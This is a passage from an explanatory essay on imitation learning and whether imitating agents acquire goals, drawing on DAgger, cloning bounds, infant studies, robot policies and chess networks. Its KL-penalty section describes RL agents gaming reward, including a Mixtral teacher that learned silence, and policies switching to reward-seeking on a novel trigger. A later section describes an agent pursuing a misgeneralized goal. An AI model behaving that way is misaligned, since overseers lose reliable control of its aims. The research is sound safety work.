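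DAgger reduces the problem by having the demonstrator label the situations that the program itself gets into. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in those situations, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a drive in which the program handles the first 40 steps and the commuter the rest with one in which the program handles the first 41. Their expected costs differ only because the program may err at step 41, and an error there adds at most $u$. The bound comes from adding up a hundred such differences, starting with a drive that the commuter handles alone and ending with one that the program handles alone.

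If $u$ is 1, the extra cost is about 1 instead of 100, although DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant. If a wrong action can put the car in a position from which even the commuter couldn't recover, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the theorem's bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can often avoid the quadratic bound, which people had often taken as a limit of cloning itself. The proof uses the chance that the program and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a whole drive. That chance is the same whether she drives or the program does, because the two produce the same drive until their first disagreement. Recordings of her driving can therefore show how often the program will leave her path. If 1% of 100-step drives contain any disagreement, the average extra loss is at most 1% of 100,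 which is 1.

They proved that cloning with the usual logarithmic loss makes this chance fall in inverse proportion to the number of recorded drives, however long the drives are. The proof assumes that the demonstrator never acts at random, and that one network handles every step and can represent her policy exactly. Quadratic growth can return if a separate policy handles each step, or if the demonstrator acts at random, like the commuter who takes the river road three mornings in four. With a random demonstrator, online correction doesn't help in general either.

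In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't make the clones do worse relative to their demonstrators. Foster and colleagues still expect cloning to sometimes be unstable in practice, because real networks may not be able to match the demonstrator exactly.

All these bounds hold for any cost on the 0-to-1 scale, including costs that were never specified to the program. An accurate enough clone of a commuter's driving gets her to work on time, and if she also likes to crowd cyclists, it will crowd them about as much as she does. So a clone's success at the demonstrator's goal isn't evidence that the clone has that goal. Compounding error is evidence that it lacks the goal, because a driver who wants to reach the office steers back when the car drifts. But this evidence is weak, because a planner that has the goal but understands unfamiliar roads poorly could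 also drive off the road.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

A demonstrator often knows something the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that this can mislead an imitator even if it has learned everything there is to learn from recordings of the demonstrator.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew. The imitator correctly learns from them that she opens the left box half the time, and that whichever box she opens contains the prize.

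Now the imitator has to choose, and it opens the left box at random. Before it looks inside, how confident should it be that the prize is there? If it treats the action as one of the demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{opened left}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1,$$

because she would have opened the left box only if the prize was in it. But the imitator's own choice had nothing to do with where the prize was. It would have opened the left box with probability one half in either case, so the right calculation is

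$$P(\text{prize left} \mid do(\text{open left})) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

The $do$ notation, from causal inference, marks an action that someone set independently rather than observed. An imitator that ignores this distinction assigns probability 1 to finding a prize that it will find only half the time.

Over a series of choices, the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A demonstrator who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the demonstrator's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other given arm, by 6, and the loss divides them by 3, so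 the odds double despite the loss. If it treats the pull as its own, only the loss counts, and the odds fall to a third of what they were.

In three printed runs of 20 pulls each, two of the imitators that made this mistake settled on a bad arm. All three that avoided it ended up mostly pulling the best one. (The runs are better read as illustrations than as data. By the stated recipe no arm ever has more than a 60% chance, but one imitator pulled the same arm 18 times in a row.)

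A demonstrator may know where she is going when the imitator does not. Suppose a chauffeur drives to the station and the airport equally often. At each of several forks, he turns left on 90% of station trips and 10% of airport trips. An imitator that doesn't know today's destination happens to turn left at the first fork. If it treats its own turn as evidence about the destination, it now assigns a 90% probability to the station, so it will probably turn left again. After a second left turn, that probability rises to nearly 99%.

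From then on it may behave much like an agent with a goal. If a road on the way to the station is closed, it finds another, as the chauffeur would on a station trip. But the passenger wants to go to the airport, and the chauffeur would have taken her there. The imitator learned from him how to pursue the station, but it is pursuing the station today because of a random turn at the first fork. An imitator that treated its turns as its own actions, rather than as evidence of the destination, would still put the station at 50% and be open to evidence.

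The mistake does no harm when the situation makes the task clear, for example when the imitator can hear the passenger name her destination. Codevilla and colleagues gave their car this kind of information through a command input. When the task is unclear, Ortega and colleagues propose that the imitator act during training while a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact says what she would have done instead. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger is meant to correct the program in unfamiliar situations, and it would add little if the program could already predict the demonstrator perfectly. Hidden knowledge causes errors no matter how large the network is or how many recordings it learns from. When Ortega and colleagues wrote, nobody had a general way to remove these errors using recordings alone.

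An imitator that reasons correctly about its own actions will experiment. It tries an arm, sees what it pays, and moves towards whatever an informed demonstrator would do. An agent that wanted the money would pull the best arm every time, but a perfect imitator will eventually pull it only 60% of the time, because that is how often the demonstrator pulls it. An observer who sees the imitator experimenting could still easily conclude that it wants the money.

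### An imitator that asks for help

The bounds on compounding error assume that the loss at each step is at most 1, and DAgger needs repeated practice drives. In the real world, some mistakes are disastrous and the imitator cannot start over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for this case in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates those probabilities only on the demonstrator's actions, not its own. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

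Suppose two models are plausible. One gives turning left a probability of 0.7 and turning right 0.3, while the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models gave the same probabilities, it wouldn't ask. If one plausible model gave turning left a probability of zero, a left turn would happen only if the demonstrator made it.

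The main assumption is that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list, with some prior probability $w$. A parameter $\alpha$ determines how improbable a model can become before the imitator stops counting it as plausible. The true model then stays plausible forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it does, the imitator's own choices never give an action more probability than the demonstrator would, because the minimum over the plausible models can't exceed the true model's value. The imitator therefore won't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

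The number of questions is also limited. If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} q_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

This sum can be finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking entirely. The proof uses the fact that when plausible models disagree, the demonstrator's answer is likely to be evidence against some of them, so each question tends to reduce the disagreement that led to it.

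The formula gives very large numbers. With two actions, a prior probability of 0.001 for the true model, and $\alpha = 0.00001$, so that the safety guarantee holds with 99% probability, the right-hand side is about $4.8 \times 10^{19}$. An imitator that acted once a second could ask at every step for more than a trillion years without exceeding this limit.

The guarantee about bad events that the demonstrator has a very small chance of causing is just as loose. With the same numbers and 1,000 steps, it gives no protection unless her probability of causing the event is less than one in a number with over 150 million zeros. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether better bounds exist.

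The method did much better than its bounds guarantee in a toy example about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the travel agent. In 32,768 steps, of which about 12,000 called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Each model was a list of 12 independent numbers, so updating half a million of them was easy. The calculation is intractable for models rich enough to represent a real person.

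This design helps if some of the models are planners with the wrong aims. Krueger's planner without human limits may remain plausible for years, because it agrees with the true model about every ordinary drive. When it recommends something she would never do, the true model blocks it. The same applies to a hostile model that predicts her perfectly until it has a chance to do harm.

But the proof assumes that each model is a list of probabilities and that a trustworthy calculation compares the models. It doesn't show that a trained network would work this way. The true model must also be among those compared, and nobody can write down a set of models that is sure to include the true model of a particular person.

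### Keeping a reward-seeker close to an imitator

When engineers train an imitator further with RL and penalise it for departing from its original policy, they usually measure the departure by the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the agent's own behaviour, of the logarithm of how much more probable the agent makes an action than the imitator does. When the penalty is one unit of reward per unit of divergence, the ideal result has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives:

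$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the imitator's probability for behaviour $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the imitator's probability for a behaviour is 0.001, and that behaviour's reward is 10 units higher than any other's, the trained agent chooses it about 96% of the time.

An agent can stay close to an imitator that is close to the demonstrator and still be far from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes an action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out, and both the imitator and the agent take it with probability 0.005. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then zero, and the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is about 0.005, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

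Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result about an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts her well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until something happens for the first time, such as the car meeting a purple traffic light, and then predicts whatever actions would earn the most reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. More recordings don't change that ratio, because both programs make the same predictions about all of them.

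When the purple light appears, the imitator alone would switch to seeking reward about once in a million times. An RL agent can make the switch every time with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. The total does not grow as the agent goes on seeking reward, because the longer program predicts those later actions.

As training data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but their number falls extremely slowly, and the agent needs only one. Preventing this requires a tight limit on divergence, which can hardly be loosened as the imitator learns more.

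To see whether anything similar happens in a real system, the researchers trained an agent based on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was how positive another program rated the student's replies. Its total divergence from Mixtral in each conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance to start the silence and little more to maintain it. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. A language model comparing transcripts judged the 20-nat agent better than plain Mixtral only 11% of the time. Making the conversation longer without raising the allowance didn't make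 the silences less common.

Probably fewer than one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Ten nats corresponds to odds of roughly one in 22,000, so the agent had probably moved further from human conversation than from the model of it.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral doesn't consider every possible program, and the agent found a simple behaviour that happened to earn high reward, not a general strategy for getting reward. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to fully show the failure they predict. But a small allowance for deviating from the imitator was enough to turn a tolerable imitation of a teacher into a bad one.

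They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Engineers would measure the agent's divergence from the imitator that asks for help, rather than from an ordinary imitator. As long as the true model stays plausible, the imitator that asks for help never overestimates the demonstrator's probabilities, so any limit on divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. The penalty is infinite for anything the demonstrator would never do.

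However, the agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help, and it can't use a brilliant method that no demonstrator would have tried. Nobody has been able to test the idea on a real system, because the imitator is intractable.

This result weakens the inference that an agent has no goals of its own because it began as an imitator. An ideal imitator without the goal of maximising reward still gives a little weight to policies that maximise it. RL can select one of these policies, and the agent then pursues reward by means that the demonstrator never showed it. The divergence penalty limits how far RL can move the agent from the imitator, but the theorem shows that behaviour can change greatly while the measured divergence stays small.

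### What success at many goals requires

Wei Dai argued that an imitator couldn't handle new situations without doing the same sort of computation as the planner it copies. The closest theorem is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It concerns agents that are given goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or achieving either of two things. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to $n$ steps in sequence.

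They proved that anyone who can watch what such an agent does when given different goals can work out how its environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability $p$, their procedure estimates $p$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a ferry sometimes fails to reach the far bank. We tell the agent to attempt the crossing 100 times and either arrive more than 50 times or arrive at most 50 times, and to signal at the start which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely one. We then repeat this with 60, 70 and 80 in place of 50. If the agent switches from the first goal to the second at around 70, the ferry arrives about 70% of the time. We can therefore infer the probability from the agent's choices, even if nothing inside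 the agent looks like a table of ferry statistics.

For a transition with $p = 0.5$, the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps reveals the probability to within 0.07. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent still reveals it to within 0.1. For a rare event, such as a bridge closing once in a thousand days, the best agent's error could be over four times the true probability, so it might not know that the bridge ever closes. An agent that cares only about the next state needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

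The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, whose rules never change, and in which every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers cases where the agent can't observe everything. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was trained, so it covers imitators. For example, a program that learned by copying a taxi driver and can take passengers almost anywhere by almost any route they request has learned how the city works.

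This supports only part of Dai's claim. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent pursues the goals it is given, and derive from this that it has a world model. Dai needs to show that success in new situations implies computation that serves a goal. Having a good world model isn't enough, since a weather forecaster can model a storm accurately without having a goal for where it goes.

The word "contain" is also used in a weak sense. It means that an outsider could recover the model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense without doing any planning. Such a table would be far too big to build for any realistic city, so a real network must use a more compact method. That method may well be planning, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

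The theorem doesn't cover the commuter's imitator, which receives no goals and has only ever driven to one office, but it does cover the taxi program, though that program's goals come from its passengers. Where the theorem applies, it rules out one reason for thinking a very general imitator might be harmless, namely that it has learned too little about the world to plan. Such an imitator has already learned how to get almost anywhere, and anyone who can give it an address can decide where it goes.

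## Experiments on small imitators

Finding out what a particular imitator has learned requires an experiment, because a theorem about all competent agents can't show this. The experimenter has to create a situation in which repeating the demonstrator's movements and pursuing her goal lead to different actions, as moving the food did with the copied mouse. Psychologists tried this on infants well before anyone tried it on robots.

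### Infants and the lamp

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with the forehead. A week later most of the infants did the same, although using a hand is easier. None of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration touched the lamp with their foreheads.

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király added a blanket to the head-touch demonstration. The adult pretended to be cold and wrapped the blanket around herself. For some infants, she held it closed with both hands, so she couldn't have used them to press the lamp. For others, it hung loosely from her shoulders and her hands lay on the table. The head touch was copied by 9 of 13 infants when her hands were free, but by only 3 of 14 when she was holding the blanket.

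The proposed explanation, called *rational imitation*, was that infants work out what the adult is trying to do and whether she had a better way to do it. If she needed her hands for the blanket, she used her head only because her hands were busy, and an infant with free hands can press the lamp normally. If she could have used her hands and didn't, there may be some reason to use the head. Behavioural cloning doesn't include this inference, so a clone of the adult would use its head in both versions, as she did.

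Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, got almost the same figures, but suspected that the sight of an adult strangely wrapped in a blanket distracted infants from what she did with her head. So for another group of infants, the adult put on the blanket before a five-minute warm-up and played ball with her feet. These infants had plenty of time to see that she couldn't use her hands, so on the rational account few of them should have copied the head touch, but 11 of 15 did.

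The opposite test was less convincing. The adult kept her hands free but put two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction, and 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate not significantly different from that in either original condition. A defender of rational imitation could also say that after five minutes of football with a handless adult, infants took doing things without hands to be part of the game, though that explanation was devised to fit the result.

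In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017), Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues found no effect of the blanket in two studies with 63 children. The adult in these studies didn't shiver or say she was cold, which may have affected the result. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely found the effect only when the adult made eye contact with the infants and called them by name. When she performed the same actions two metres away without looking at them, whether her hands were free made no significant difference.

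| Study and condition | Copied the head touch, adult's hands free | Copied it, adult's hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original study of 2002 | 69% | 21% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressing the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants already used to the blanket | – | 73% |
| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces on the table | 53% | – |
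| Heimann and colleagues, both studies together | 46% | 46% |

Another explanation doesn't require infants to reason. To touch a lamp with their heads, infants usually lean on their hands, and an adult whose hands are on the table is in the same posture. Seeing her may trigger a movement they can already make. Heimann and colleagues describe experiments by Markus Paulus and others that support this explanation. A reply, *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argues that these experiments also fit rational imitation. For example, infants copied less when the lamp failed to light up, but an adult who touches a lamp that doesn't light up may appear to have a different goal.

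Infants also don't always copy an odd movement that the adult could have avoided. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, infants of the same age watched an adult with free hands hit a cup with her elbow, but then hit it themselves with their hands.

Király and Gergely, who had helped to propose rational imitation, now admit that it was unfalsifiable as it stood, because infants' behavior counted as evidence of reasoning whether or not they copied the head touch. In the newer account, an adult who addresses an infant appears to be teaching, and the infant learns a small hierarchy of goals: to light the lamp, to do so by touching it, and to touch it with the head. In support of this, only 3 of the 28 infants who copied the head touch used their foreheads at first. The others used their mouths, noses or cheeks, or just brought their heads close to the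 lamp, so they were reproducing contact between head and lamp rather than the adult's exact movement.

Researchers therefore disagree about why infants copy the odd movement, but infants reproduce the outcome much more reliably than the movement. In all of these lamp studies infants also used their hands, which no adult had shown them, and in the study by Király and colleagues every infant used them first. We would expect this of an imitator that pursues the demonstrator's goal. But infants probably like bright lamps anyway and already know how to press things, while a network trained from scratch starts with neither that preference nor that skill.

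### When the movement is the goal

Slightly older children often copy actions that are plainly useless. If they see someone tap a box before opening it to take out a toy, many of them tap the box too. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. The children may think the tapping helps or is the proper way to open the box, or they may want to be like the person they are copying. March, Rigby Dames and colleagues propose instead, in *The role of context in “overimitation”*, that children sometimes take the movement itself to be the goal, as it is in dancing.

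In their first experiment, 30 children aged two to five watched an adult perform actions in a peculiar way. In one task she hopped coins across a table, either into a box or to an unmarked spot. A child can skip the hopping if it is only a way to get coins into the box, but when there is no box, the hopping itself may be the purpose of the action. On a scale from 0 to 2, children scored 1.53 for copying the manner of the movement when it had no outside goal and 0.87 when it had one. They reproduced the end result about equally well either way.

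In a further experiment, the adult put the coins in the box every time but hopped them somewhere else first. Children copied the hopping more when she hopped the coins to blank spots (a score of 1.42) than when she sorted them onto coloured plates (0.93). The hopping might have been easier to notice with fewer objects on the table, so March and colleagues also compared two conditions with identical objects. The difference was smaller (1.52 against 1.18) and only just significant. In most of the tests, the adult who gave the demonstrations also scored the children and knew which condition they were in.

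If March and colleagues are right, a very faithful copy may come from habit or from a goal of moving in that way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could make the coins too heavy to hop with one hand. A child who wants to hop them might use both hands, whereas one who is only repeating a movement would probably push with one hand and fail. Similarly, a machine that copies every detail may still be pursuing a goal, though perhaps not the demonstrator's.

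### Imitators that learn the wrong cue

Suppose a light on a car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. She brakes for a pedestrian for two seconds while a camera that can see the dashboard takes ten pictures a second. The light is off in the first of the 20 pictures and on in the other 19. A network that has learned "brake if the light is on" therefore predicts 19 of the 20 braking actions correctly, but it never starts to brake when it drives by itself, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed.

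This example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine. With the dashboard covered, an imitator trained the same way has to rely on the pedestrian, so it drives better with less information. The researchers created a similar problem in Atari video games by adding the player's previous action to the picture. Imitators trained on these pictures predicted recorded play well, but played worse than those trained on the ordinary pictures.

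The remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs ignored, then find the right subset by letting the network play or by asking an expert. An intervention was needed, as with the mouse, because the bad cue predicted the recordings so well that they couldn't show which inputs to ignore.

Missing information can have a similar effect. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018) started from a network that forecast where a driver would go but had no input for traffic lights. Once the car had stopped, the forecasts sometimes showed no preference for moving forward again. Adding the state of the light as an input fixed this. Without that input, a network's best clue about whether a car will stay stopped may be that it is already stopped.

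A robot in *LTM* (2026) had to move a requested number of objects out of a box. The standard policy had no memory, so it couldn't count the objects it had moved. It tended to keep removing objects until the number left in the box was about the average left in the demonstrations. If that average was four and the box held six, the robot would tend to take two objects even when asked for one. Averaged over requests for one to four objects, this policy succeeded in 11% of trials, while a version with a memory of what it had done succeeded in 82.5%.

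The standard policy in this experiment looks rather goal-directed, because "leave about four objects in the box" is an outcome and predicts how many objects the robot will take from a box it has never seen. Nobody demonstrated or wanted that goal. Learning the wrong cue can therefore produce something that behaves like a goal, rather than a blind habit, when the cue is a state of the world that the imitator's own actions bring about. Here the mistake came from a missing input, and adding a memory largely corrected it.

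### Robots whose target has moved

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Several policies succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test tasks are the same as those in the training demonstrations, with objects shifted too slightly for a person to notice.

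Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty spot where it usually stood. The robot also picked up the dressing as usual when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies have memorised movements and scenes. The three examples support this to different degrees. A robot that grasps the soup might be pursuing a goal such as "put whatever stands there in the basket", and a robot that gets a meaningless instruction may reasonably do the task that fits the scene. Grasping at nothing is stronger evidence against a goal, although the demonstrations presumably never showed what to do when the target was missing. The examples also describe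 single cases, with no count of how often each failure happened.

When an object was moved, the arm tended to reach for its old position. The success of two policies, OpenVLA and pi0, fell to zero once the object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place. A stronger policy, pi0.5, which had more varied training data, sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with changed positions, it succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never did. An agent that wanted a bottle but lacked the skill to find it in a new place could also fail, but it would have no reason to reach for the place where the bottle used to be.

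Zhou and colleagues also tested combined tasks. The policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. It had apparently learned each task as a separate routine.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) provides a cleaner test, because the robot can do what the new instruction asks. Each scene contains six objects, and the experimenters leave the scene unchanged but ask for a different one of the six. One policy, FastWAM, still completed the original task in at least 95% of trials and completed the new one in at most 0.5%. If the training data paired each scene with only one instruction, the network could predict the demonstrator's actions from the image alone, and using the instruction would not have reduced the cloning loss.

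As the title suggests, a probe may find the requested object represented in a policy whose arm goes elsewhere.

Imitation can produce much more flexible behaviour when a goal comes from outside. Rhinehart and colleagues trained a network to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow any given path. On its own, they say, the network produces expert-like manoeuvres that "will not have a specific goal". To give the car one, they let a planner choose the path $s$ that maximises

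$$\log q(s \mid \phi) + \log p(G \mid s, \phi),$$

where $\phi$ is what the car observes, $q$ measures how expert-like the path is, and $p$ measures how well it fits the goal $G$.

Suppose staying in lane scores 0.5 for resembling expert driving and 0.01 for reaching the goal, turning left at the junction scores 0.1 and 0.6, and cutting across oncoming traffic scores 0.0001 and 0.99. Adding the logarithms of the two scores ranks the paths by the product of the scores, which is 0.005, 0.06 and about 0.0001 respectively, so the car turns left. In simulation, the car avoided potholes that had never appeared in training. When given goals on the wrong side of the road, it drove towards them on the correct side. The imitator learned its driving style from the demonstrator, but its goal came from a route planner.

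### Following a bad guide

Some agents learn to imitate without any cloning. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand et al., 2023) describes agents trained with RL in a simulated landscape of hills and obstacles. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, and it gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. An expert that knows the order is often present. The agent gets no reward for resembling the expert, but following it is the easiest way to score. In some episodes the expert disappears partway through, and agents trained this way learned to retrace the route from memory.

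In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the anti-expert, even though it could observe the penalties it received. It still crossed the landscape competently, so it hadn't lost its skills. Shah and colleagues say it had learned the goal of following its partner instead of visiting the spheres in the right order.

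This is a goal tied to another agent, like the goal of the assistant in Shah's older example, which switches from X to Y when Shah does. But that assistant is supposed to serve Shah's wishes, while the behavior of the agent among the spheres depends only on where its partner goes. It would presumably follow a partner that went the wrong way by accident as readily as one that did so on purpose.

Another reading is that the agent wants to visit the spheres in the right order and relies completely on its partner to show it that order. The partner was always right in training, so the agent never learned to doubt it. Following the anti-expert is consistent with both readings. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by offering the agent two partners, a familiar one that keeps earning penalties and a stranger that earns rewards. Unlike an agent that only wants company, one that wants the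 reward has a reason to switch to the stranger, provided that its training taught it to compare partners.

The experiment shows that RL can produce a stable goal of imitating, even when the reward is for something else, but it doesn't show that cloning would. A clone of the expert would learn which way the expert moves in each situation, and nothing in its training would specifically teach it to keep another agent in sight.

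### Chess players that beat their teachers

A network that plays better than everyone it imitated can seem to have acquired the goal of winning. Zhang and colleagues trained such networks in *Transcendence* (2024). Each network learned to predict the next part of online chess game records, using only games by players below a certain rating. Networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% in a match.

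The improvement depends on how the network chooses moves. Engineers can set a *temperature* $\tau$, which changes the network's probability $\pi(a)$ for each move to

$$\pi_\tau(a) = \frac{\pi(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1 the network plays as its training data suggests, mistakes included. At low temperatures it nearly always plays its most probable move.

Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the good move, and 12% make each of five different blunders. A faithful imitator blunders 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the good move has weight $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the blunders together have weight $5 \times 0.12^2 = 0.072$, so the network finds the good move 69% of the time. At temperature 0.1 it almost always finds the good move. The network's choice amounts to a vote among many players, whose mistakes mostly cancel out because they differ, so no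 single player has to be good at every kind of position.

This requires no goal of winning. If 60% of weak players would take a pawn and lose their queen as a result, the same procedure makes that move nearly every time. Voting also helps less when the players have little to learn from one another, and a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them in the same way. Positions where most weak players make the same mistake would be a good test for a goal, because a network that was working out how to win would do better there than the vote.

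A model trained to imitate the commuter would also stop missing her exit when sampled at a low temperature, even if it did not represent her destination.

### What the chess networks represent

Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a similar network, trained on millions of human games written as text. The training included neither the rules nor any depiction of the board. Simple probes could still read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and could usually classify the players as strong or weak.

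Estimating a player's skill helps predict their moves, because strong and weak players move differently in the same position. The network's estimate of skill also affected how it played. Karvonen started some games with random moves, so the positions looked like those of terrible players, and the network then played badly. When he adjusted its internal activity in the direction that the probes associated with skill, it won up to 2.6 times as often.

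Unfamiliar positions are hard for any player, so some of the bad play was probably due to a lack of skill. But the adjustment didn't teach the network any chess, so it must have been able to play better than it did. A player trying to win would use all her skill in any opening, but this network played about as well as it predicted the players in the record would. That is good evidence that it was imitating, and that it used whatever it had learned about winning to predict moves.

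A planner, by contrast, has to consider what comes later. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. In suitable puzzles, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. When they altered the activity directly, changes at the squares where future moves would take place had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move, so the network was using the information about the future.

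Leela's network learned this from the program's games against itself rather than from human games. The program chooses its moves with a search, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will prefer. In a sense the network is still an imitator, but it copies a strong, consistent planner that always looks ahead. Because it must predict in one pass what the search finds by examining many positions, training favors some look-ahead within the network. Training a network to copy 1,000-rated humans favors look-ahead much less, because those players often don't look two turns ahead themselves.

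The evidence comes from puzzles chosen because look-ahead matters in them, and it doesn't show a general search that could serve any goal. If we reversed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, we should expect the network, without further training, to keep looking for checkmates. It would have learned part of a planning process with the old aim built in.

### What the demonstrations have to vary

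These results are less contradictory than they look, because the imitators' training data differed in how much learning about goals would improve prediction. If every recorded scene has one target in the same place, the rule "go to that place" predicts the demonstrator's behavior as well as the rule "pursue the target", and training does not favor the more complicated rule. If the demonstrator's behavior across many different situations can be explained only by her destination, a network that predicts her well will have to use the destination, or something that changes along with it.

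An imitator may also learn the habits of the person it imitates. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) use imitators to guess where someone is going. They train a separate policy for each possible destination, then check which policy best matches the first part of a new journey. In their example, a person always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although going east first would take just as long, so if she sets off east, she is probably going to work.

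Recognisers based on optimal behaviour miss this, because they treat both routes to the grocery as equally good. In a small grid world with habits of this sort, the imitators identified goals almost perfectly. A method that learned the best route to each goal by RL scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each imitator had learned from trips to one place, and it copied the preferred route as much as the destination. If someone closed the park, we couldn't tell from the recordings alone whether an imitator would go round it to the grocery or walk up to the gate and stop.

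An imitator can learn to plan without learning the right goal. Looking ahead helped Leela's network copy a strong search, and it would probably help an imitator of any demonstrator whose choices depend on consequences that simple cues don't predict. The agent among the spheres was skilled and pursued a goal persistently, but that goal was to follow its partner. A competent imitator can therefore plan well towards a stand-in for the demonstrator's goal, which is more dangerous than closing a gripper on empty air.

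The robot experiments suggest a direct way to test whether varied demonstrations are enough to make a policy use the goal. Engineers could train two policies on the same number of demonstrations. One set would pair each scene with a single instruction, and the other would shuffle the instructions among the scenes. If the policy trained on shuffled instructions reaches for whatever object the experimenter names, even after she moves the objects to positions that appeared in no demonstration, then the varied demonstrations were enough. If it still reaches for the old positions, it has learned to respond to the instructions but not to locate the named object.

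## Language models as imitators of human writers

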